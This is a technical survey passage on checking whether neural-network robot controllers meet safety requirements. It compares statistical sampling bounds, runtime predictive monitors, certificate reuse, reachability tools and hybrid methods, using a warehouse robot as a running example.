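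Policies from four standard reinforcement learning methods violated the constraints in 2.55% to 54.05% of scenarios. The comparison was uneven because the new method trained on 1,000 processor cores for 2.46 hours on the cart task, while the others used one core for about four hours. Restarting the verification means each attempt uses fresh data, but it doesn't account for repeated attempts, so the confidence is below 99% unless δ is divided among the attempts.

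Two final policies did equally well in simulation, but only one had been trained with noise in its observations and actions. On the real cart, that policy settled in 58 to 86 steps, while the other took at least 699 and in one run needed all 1,000. The noise-trained policy also flew the real quadrotor most smoothly, with and without a large fan blowing at it. The linear controller failed when the fan was on.

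Policies from the first training stage had also passed verification, on the smaller region. The first-stage cart policy trained without noise failed to stabilize the pole. Neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in a second, more realistic simulator. The 1% bound covers only the scenarios in the first simulator, so these failures don't contradict it.

Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer and can indicate in advance how good a policy is. The evidence is thin because it covers only two systems and two stages of training, and the later policies had also trained for longer. A large region is a good reason to try a policy on hardware, but the paper leaves to future work the link between simulated verification and guarantees for the real robot.

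### Keeping part of a guarantee after a local change

Sometimes the change affects only a known part of the warehouse, such as a room with a wet floor. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how much of a certificate's guarantee still holds after such a change.

Their certificate is a non-negative function C that is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state. C falls on average at each step until the run reaches its target or C reaches 1/(1 − ρ). By the inequality behind the sequential test, a quantity like this rises from 1 to a level m with probability at most 1/m. C therefore reaches 1/(1 − ρ) with probability at most 1 − ρ, so the robot reaches its target safely with probability at least ρ.

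Now suppose the dynamics change in some region, in any way at all, and let m be the lowest value of C there. The robot enters the region with probability at most 1/m. If it never enters, the change doesn't affect it. The new guarantee is

ρ_new = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m)

If m is below 1, nothing is left of the guarantee.

In one example, a robot moves between two rooms of a nine-room warehouse with a guarantee of ρ = 0.88. When another room becomes unsafe, the guarantee falls to 0.70 because the lowest value of C in that room is about 3.3. For a longer journey whose usual route crosses the changed room, the guarantee drops to zero. Multiplying the updated guarantees along other routes identifies a detour that uses the existing policies and has a guarantee of at least 0.33.

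Computing a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average, and VeRecycle cut that time by three orders of magnitude. For journeys across the warehouse, its guarantees averaged 0.38, compared with 0.20 for certificates built from scratch and 0.42 for refined versions of the old certificates. These guarantees are low for a robot in service, but a quick result can show whether a slower calculation is worth running.

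VeRecycle needs an existing certificate, which the methods it builds on compute from a known model. With only recorded runs, a checker can use the same idea by counting every run that entered the changed region as a failure. If none of 300 runs violated φ and six crossed a spot where there is now a spill, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability rises from 1% to 3.9%. This assumes that the spill's location doesn't depend on the recorded runs and that the robot doesn't react to the spill before reaching it.

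### Warning before a violation

None of these corrections helps with a change that nobody has noticed. A monitor can run alongside the controller and warn when a violation seems close. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, do this from recent readings alone:

1. Keep the last few recorded states.
2. Estimate the current speed, acceleration and so on from the differences between them.
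3. Extend the motion over the next h steps with a Taylor polynomial.
4. Warn if any predicted state breaks the rule.

Suppose the warehouse robot's last three distance readings, 0.1 seconds apart, are 2.00, 1.90 and 1.78 m. The gap is closing at 1.2 m/s, up from 1.0 m/s, so the estimated acceleration is 2 m/s² towards the person. The predicted distance after s seconds is

1.78 − 1.2s − s²

This falls below 0.5 m after 0.68 seconds. A monitor that assumes constant speed predicts 1.07 seconds, so it would not raise an alarm if it checked only one second ahead.

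Extrapolation needs an error bound, and that requires a limit on how sharply the motion can change. For the constant-speed version, if acceleration never exceeds a and readings are τ seconds apart, the error after s seconds is at most

a · s · (s + τ) / 2

With a = 3 m/s² and τ = 0.1, the prediction can be off by up to 0.45 m after half a second and 1.65 m after a full second. To catch every breach of the 0.5 m rule one second ahead, the monitor must warn whenever it predicts less than 2.15 m, which could be most of the time in a busy warehouse. Henzinger and colleagues prove a bound for higher-degree polynomials, but it includes a remainder of unspecified size, so it describes how the error grows without giving a usable number.

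The monitor was tested on simulated racing cars that had to stay at least 0.5 m from the edge of the track. The table gives the share of unsafe steps that came without a warning (missed) and the share of safe steps with a false alarm.

| Controllers, horizon | Taylor: missed | Taylor: false alarms | Constant speed: missed | Constant speed: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following, 0.5 s | 0.1% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
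| Path-following, 1 s | 0.9% | 9.9% | 13.0% | 23.6% |
| Gap-seeking, 0.5 s | 0.7% | 5.4% | 19.2% | 1.8% |
| Gap-seeking, 1 s | 0.3% | 26.2% | 8.9% | 19.8% |

The Taylor monitor missed far fewer violations throughout, but its false alarms rose steeply as the horizon lengthened. For the gap-seeking controllers, which drive less smoothly, the monitor with a one-second horizon would sound for about 16 seconds in every minute of safe driving. On a simulated F-16, neither monitor missed a violation. The Taylor monitor had fewer false alarms, although the reported rates (1.1% against 14%) don't match the reported counts.

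Unsafe steps come in stretches, and the later ones are easy to predict because the car is already too close to the edge. The time of the first warning is therefore more informative. With the half-second horizon, the first warning came on average 0.47 seconds before a gap-seeking car became unsafe and 0.50 seconds before a path-following one did. These warnings are useful only if half a second is long enough to act. The warehouse robot needs about a quarter of a second to stop from 1.5 m/s on a dry floor, but more than three quarters of a second on a wet one.

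The racing controllers were conventional, and the simulated readings were exact. If each of the warehouse robot's distance readings can be off by 0.05 m, the estimated acceleration can be off by 20 m/s², so the readings would need smoothing first. No extrapolation from earlier readings can predict the jump in recorded distance when a person steps out from behind a shelf.

A learned model can represent several possible futures. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate many continuations of the current state, sorts them by type of behaviour, and calibrates a robustness interval for each type. For a car at a crossroads, a single interval would mix safe and forbidden turns, while separate intervals show that only the right turn breaks the rule. In three of five tests, the separate intervals together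 covered about half the width of a single interval. Intervals for rarely seen behaviours could be infinitely wide, which at least makes the lack of data obvious. The study reports coverage (the target was 90%) but no false-alarm or miss rates.

These intervals come from calibration runs, so they have the same weakness as the original test. When a new pedestrian or vehicle appears, Cairoli and colleagues recalibrate using simulations of its behaviour, so the guarantee depends on how realistic those simulations are. The coverage also applies to one prediction at a time, not to a whole run.

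A warning can also trigger an automatic response. The monitor in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) overrides the controller when the lowest robustness in its prediction range is negative. As with a safety filter, the final test has to include the override.

### When to repeat the whole test

The checker should repeat the test with fresh runs if any of these is true:

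- Someone has changed the controller, its software, a sensor or the override, however slightly.
- Something else has changed, and no known w, d or affected region keeps the corrected bound below the limit.
- Violations in service are too frequent for the claimed bound.

For the last condition, a sequential test can run for as long as the robot is in service. To check a claim that the violation probability is at most 1%, the score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 3 after each violation and by 0.97/0.99 after each pass. The whole test is repeated if the score ever reaches 20. If the violation probability stays at or below 1%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Three violations in the first 17 runs would be enough to reach 20, as would four in the first 72.

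## Choosing between a model-free and a model-based check

Every retest of the warehouse robot takes hundreds of new runs. Someone who has equations for the plant, with a trusted bound on their error, can instead calculate where every run of the closed loop could go. The better choice depends mainly on how accurate the equations are, how low the violation rate has to be, and whether the calculation can handle the controller.

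### How a model-based check works

The calculation follows a whole set of states instead of a single run:

1. Start with a set that contains every allowed starting state.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose anywhere in the set.
3. Push the set through the plant's equations for one control step, using those actions and allowing for disturbances and model error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the horizon.

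If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, no run of the model does either.

The second step needs a network verifier. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading one works. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines. For a ReLU neuron r whose input v lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, the lines are

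αv ≤ r(v) ≤ u(v − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α from 0 to 1

The verifier works backwards from the network's output, combining these lines into two linear functions of the state that bound that output from above and below. It can bound the plant's equations in the same way because it also has such lines for sines, products and other common operations.

Keeping the bounds as functions of the state makes a large difference. Let e be the warehouse robot's speed minus its target speed, starting anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2 m/s. Suppose the policy removes half of any excess speed r(e) at each step and ignores any shortfall, so the next value of e is e − 0.5r(e). The crudest calculation bounds r(e) separately from e. Since r(e) is between 0 and 0.2, this puts the next e between −0.3 and 0.2. The lower bound comes from an impossible case, in which the robot is already 0.2 m/s too slow but brakes as if it were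 0.2 m/s too fast.

| Steps | True range of e | Separate intervals | Linear bounds, α = 0 | Linear bounds, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 to 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 to 0.025 | −0.5 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.025 |
| 200 | −0.2 to 0.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.0 |

After 20 seconds, the separate intervals include states where a robot drives backwards at the speed of a car. The linear bounds don't grow, and they are exact when α = 1.

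When the bounds are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the set in two and bounds each half. Splitting this example at e = 0 makes the neuron linear on each half, so the bounds are exact for any α. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, but halving each of 12 state variables once already gives 4,096.

The verifier first searches for a counterexample, because finding one ends the check quickly. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

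### Why the sets grow

Each step starts from the previous enclosure, so it carries forward any states in that enclosure that the system cannot reach. With several state variables, the enclosure's shape also matters, because a box around a long, tilted set contains many states outside that set.

Many tools therefore use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the error. The polynomial preserves information about which speeds go with which positions, but the error interval doesn't, and it tends to widen with every step.

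The polynomial can also be a poor fit. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) points out that a Taylor expansion is most accurate near one point, while a reachability tool needs accuracy across a whole set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) with x between −1 and 1, a degree-10 Taylor polynomial gives an enclosure 30 million times wider than the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. The problem with Taylor polynomials is worst where a controller switches sharply between two behaviours. Replacing them with Chebyshev polynomials turned some "unknown" verdicts into proofs.

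An "unknown" verdict can therefore mean that the controller is unsafe, or that it is safe but the sets are too wide to show it.

### What current tools can verify

An annual competition tests these tools on simulated plants with neural controllers. In the 2026 edition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

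The table gives results for three of the tools. A time means that the tool proved the requirement.

| Benchmark | State variables, control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6, 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches a height and stays there | 12, 50 | 33 s | 58 min | Unknown |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4, 20 | Unknown | 67 s | 14 min |
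| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard training | 4, 30 | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
| Same, robust training | 4, 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4, 500 | 227 s, for fewer starts | Unknown | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4, 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12, but no tool verified the docking spacecraft, which has four and follows linear equations. Simulated docking runs look stable, but CORA's computed reachable set grows uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the requirement, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other craft. This requirement is nonlinear because speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of squares of state variables.

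Some of the proofs cover much less than the original problem. For the pole on a cart, the CORA proof required shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the starting region by volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor requirement only after six starting ranges were shrunk to a hundredth of their width.

Training the controller with verification in mind makes it much easier to verify. For the obstacle task, training on sets of states instead of single points made CORA's proof about 180 times faster.

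The tools already solved essentially the same benchmarks in 2025, so the main progress since then has been in speed. JuliaReach's proof for the double pendulum, for example, used to take 40 minutes.

The warehouse robot has 200 steps, more than every benchmark in the table except the cart-pole. A proof may still be possible, but the number of steps makes it harder if the robot's speed and position are sensitive to small errors.

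### What no algorithm can decide

Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove that no algorithm can determine, for every neural controller, whether the closed loop ever reaches a given set of states. The result holds even for a trivial plant that only returns the network's output as the next state.

The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple program in which each line adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another line if the counter is zero. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind will eventually stop. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes the current line number and the two counters as inputs and outputs their next values. The closed loop then runs the program one line per step, so it reaches the last line exactly when the program stops. The proof needs only a single starting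 state and a network with six hidden layers and integer weights.

The result concerns loops that run for an unlimited time, so it leaves several useful checks possible:

- With a fixed horizon, the difficulty can disappear. A ReLU network turns a set with flat sides into finitely many such sets. If the plant does too, a checker can in principle compute every set up to step 200, although the number of pieces may become unmanageable.
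- A search can find every violation that exists, given enough time. Schilling and Zimmermann show this for plants that a certain kind of automaton can describe, including ones that switch between linear rules. If the controller is safe, the search may never end.
- A proof for a particular controller may still succeed, for example with a certificate. No method can succeed for all of them.

### The case for sampling

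The number of runs needed for a violation bound doesn't depend on the controller. A checker needs 299 runs without a violation to show a violation rate of at most 1%, whether the policy has 100 neurons or a billion. Lindemann and colleagues likewise see the lack of assumptions about the learned model as a strength of conformal prediction.

A model-based tool has to support every operation inside the controller. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) considers controllers that choose each action by running a few steps of gradient descent on a cost function. To compute reachable sets, Le and colleagues had to develop a new method that treats every gradient step as part of the system. For a pole on a cart, the gradient for a single action is a fraction with 31,158 nonlinear terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. A model-free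 check that counts failures doesn't require analyzing these gradients, because it only involves running the controller.

Sampling also accounts for effects that nobody has modelled, such as worn tyres, late sensor messages and people's habits, provided they occur as often in the test as in use.

### The case for proof

A proof covers every starting state and every disturbance within its limits, including disturbances chosen to cause a failure. A violation rate doesn't describe that case, because an adversary doesn't have to choose disturbances at random.

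One of the competition's benchmarks shows the difference. A set of networks advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot can choose among several permitted accelerations. With an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay safely apart if the pilot always picks the middle value, but enter the near-collision zone if the pilot always picks the value that brings them closer together. A test with typical pilots might never reveal the second outcome.

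The requirement covers every sequence of choices, but Sasaki and colleagues report tool results for only those two fixed rules. Always choosing the acceleration that looks worst now may not be the worst plan over ten steps, because each choice also changes the advice that follows. So a "verified" result for that rule doesn't prove the full requirement.

Proofs also apply only to the model as written. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the network chooses a new torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next choice. Three tools proved that this controller meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that updates continuously, and it found a run that violates the requirement. The network and the pendulum are the same in both cases, so the small difference in timing changed the result. If a real controller's timing varies, the model has to include that variation.

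Xie and Alanwar state that their certificates apply to the step-by-step approximation of the physics that a simulator would use. Covering the true continuous motion requires an extra error term at each step and another for the time between steps.

### What the test runs cost

For the warehouse robot, with 20-second runs and 95% confidence, the driving time without any violation is:

| Violation probability at most | Clean runs | Driving time for one robot |
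|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 17 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 7 days |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1.9 years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 1,900 years |

These times don't include resetting the robot. If moving it to a new starting point takes 40 seconds, the 299 runs take about five hours. The runs also need to be spread over enough days to include different floors, shifts and crowds.

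Using a hundred robots would cut the one-in-a-billion test to 19 years, but robots in the same building face the same conditions, such as wet floors, so their runs aren't fully independent. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time would take 1.9 years on one machine, but the result would apply to the simulator rather than the real robots.

A model-based proof may take only minutes, but it can't support a one-in-a-billion claim about the real robot unless the model's error bound is at least that reliable. Testing can't establish that reliability, for the same reason it can't establish the violation rate directly, so the bound has to come from physics or from a design that physically prevents larger errors, such as a mechanical speed limiter.

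### Proving the modelled part and calibrating the rest

Often a checker has good equations for the machine but not for what its sensors see. A hybrid method measures the sensing error statistically and proves the rest. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) develop one in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. It assumes that the plant's equations and the controller are known, while the sensor and the network that interprets it stay a black box:

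1. Record runs of the closed loop, with both the true state and the perception network's estimate.
2. Divide the state space into regions, because the error may be much larger in some places than in others.
3. For each region, score a run by its largest perception error there, and use conformal prediction to find a bound on that score.
4. Compute reachable sets from the known equations, letting the error take any value within the current region's bound.

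The method divides the allowed failure probability, 5% in the study, among the regions. Averaged over calibration sets, the probability is at least 95% that a new run keeps its perception error within every bound and therefore stays inside the computed sets.

The first test was Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A perception network estimates its position from blurred images of 400 by 600 pixels, and a small neural controller chooses the thrust. Of 4,000 recorded runs, the researchers used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions, the total width of the sets over 90 steps was 4.360, compared with 5.508 for the best version of an earlier method whose error bounds depend on time instead of position. Computing the sets took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method, because a set that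 overlaps several regions has to be split and followed separately in each. In 95.2% of the test runs, the perception errors stayed within the bounds.

For its proof, the paper describes 200 slices of the starting range, each 0.0001 wide. These add up to 0.02, but the starting range is 0.1 wide, so either the slice width is a misprint or the proof covers only a fifth of the range.

The second test was a simulated racing car, a tenth of full size, that uses lidar to steer around a corner. The car follows known equations that assume its tyres never slip. Here the regions helped much less:

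| | Nine regions | Time-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Total area of the sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Verified distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Computing time | 212.5 hours | 195.5 hours |

Most of the computation time was due to the steering, which is always hard left or hard right. The calculation splits in two whenever a set contains some states that call for left and others that call for right. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by merging similar ones. They allowed up to 300 branches for the table above, but a limit of 100 gave the same verified distance in 109 hours. A limit of 25 took 49 hours and reduced the verified distance to 9 cm, because the merged sets were much wider.

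As with reach tubes, counting failures gives a tighter bound than the hybrid for a single requirement, such as "never touch a wall". If none of the 4,000 recorded runs hit a wall, the violation probability is at most 0.075% with 95% confidence, compared with 5% for the hybrid. Lowering the hybrid's bound to 0.1%, with that 0.1% split equally among nine regions, would take at least 8,999 calibration runs through each region.

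The hybrid has the advantage of separating the two sources of risk. As long as the perception error stays within its bounds, the proof holds for every start and for the worst possible sequence of errors. The hybrid also shows where better perception would help most, such as near the corner in the racing test, where most of the large errors occurred. But the calibration depends on where the controller drives, so a retrained controller needs new calibration runs.

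### A hybrid check for the warehouse robot

A simpler hybrid can check how the warehouse robot brakes for a stationary person. If the robot's speed never exceeds 1.5 m/s and the friction coefficient is never below 0.2, full braking stops it within 0.57 m. It therefore has to start braking at least 1.07 m away to stay at least 0.5 m from the person, and the check must also allow for the 0.15 m it can travel between two decisions.

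Only the error in the distance reading is still unknown. Suppose that in 299 independent runs with motion capture, the reading was never off by more than 0.1 m. Then, with 95% confidence, the error stays within 0.1 m throughout at least 99% of runs. Adding the three distances gives 1.07 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1.32 m, or 1.33 m after rounding up.

A network verifier can now check that the policy brakes fully for every speed up to 1.5 m/s and every distance reading of 1.33 m or less, whatever the other inputs. If the policy does so, and the person is in view from further away, the robot keeps its distance in at least 99% of runs, with 95% confidence. This avoids computing 200 steps of reachable sets, because the stopping distance covers the rest of the run.

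The proof doesn't cover people who walk towards the robot or step out from behind a shelf. Those cases still need test runs.

### Six questions for choosing a method

| Question | Favours sampling | Favours a model-based proof | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a model with a trusted error bound? | No | Yes | For braking, not for people |
| Can the checker reset the system and draw independent runs? | Yes | No | Yes, over many days |
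| Are disturbances random or adversarial? | Random | Adversarial, within known limits | Mostly random |
| What violation rate is tolerable? | About 0.01% or more per run | Much lower, or none | 0.1% |
| How long is the horizon? | Any fixed length | Short, or unlimited if a certificate exists | 200 steps |
| How often will the controller change? | Rarely | Often | Monthly |

The first two questions come first because each can rule out a method. A proof needs the trusted error bound, and a violation bound needs the independent runs. With neither, the checker can still search for failures but can't give a guarantee. If both are available, the choice depends on the other four questions. A model that covers only part of the system is a reason to use a hybrid.

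If the plant's equations are unknown but it has a simple known form, such as linear, the checker can compute guaranteed sets from data, and the answers in the "proof" column apply.

Sampling has an advantage over a long finite horizon because the work it requires grows only in proportion to the length of a run, while reachable sets can grow exponentially. If the horizon is unlimited, a model-based check has the advantage, because no number of finite runs can establish that the requirement always holds, whereas a certificate that proves it may exist.

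Proof is more practical when the controller changes often, because a tool can check each new version overnight without a robot. At 0.1%, the warehouse robot's test takes 2,995 runs, or 17 hours of driving, per version, which is practical once a month but not every night. If the engineers retrain more often, they can run the braking proof on every version, search for failures in a simulator, and save the driving test for versions they intend to put into service.

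For this robot, it is therefore best to use both methods. The proof covers braking for a visible, stationary person on any floor within the assumed friction range, including floors that the test runs missed. The count covers the full requirement φ, with real people and with difficult situations arising as often as they do in practice. For a fleet making 1,000 trips a day, a violation rate of 0.1% allows an average of one violation a day. If that is too many, adding test runs soon becomes impractical, and it is better to lower the robot's speed or add a separate emergency brake with a simple model that engineers can verify.
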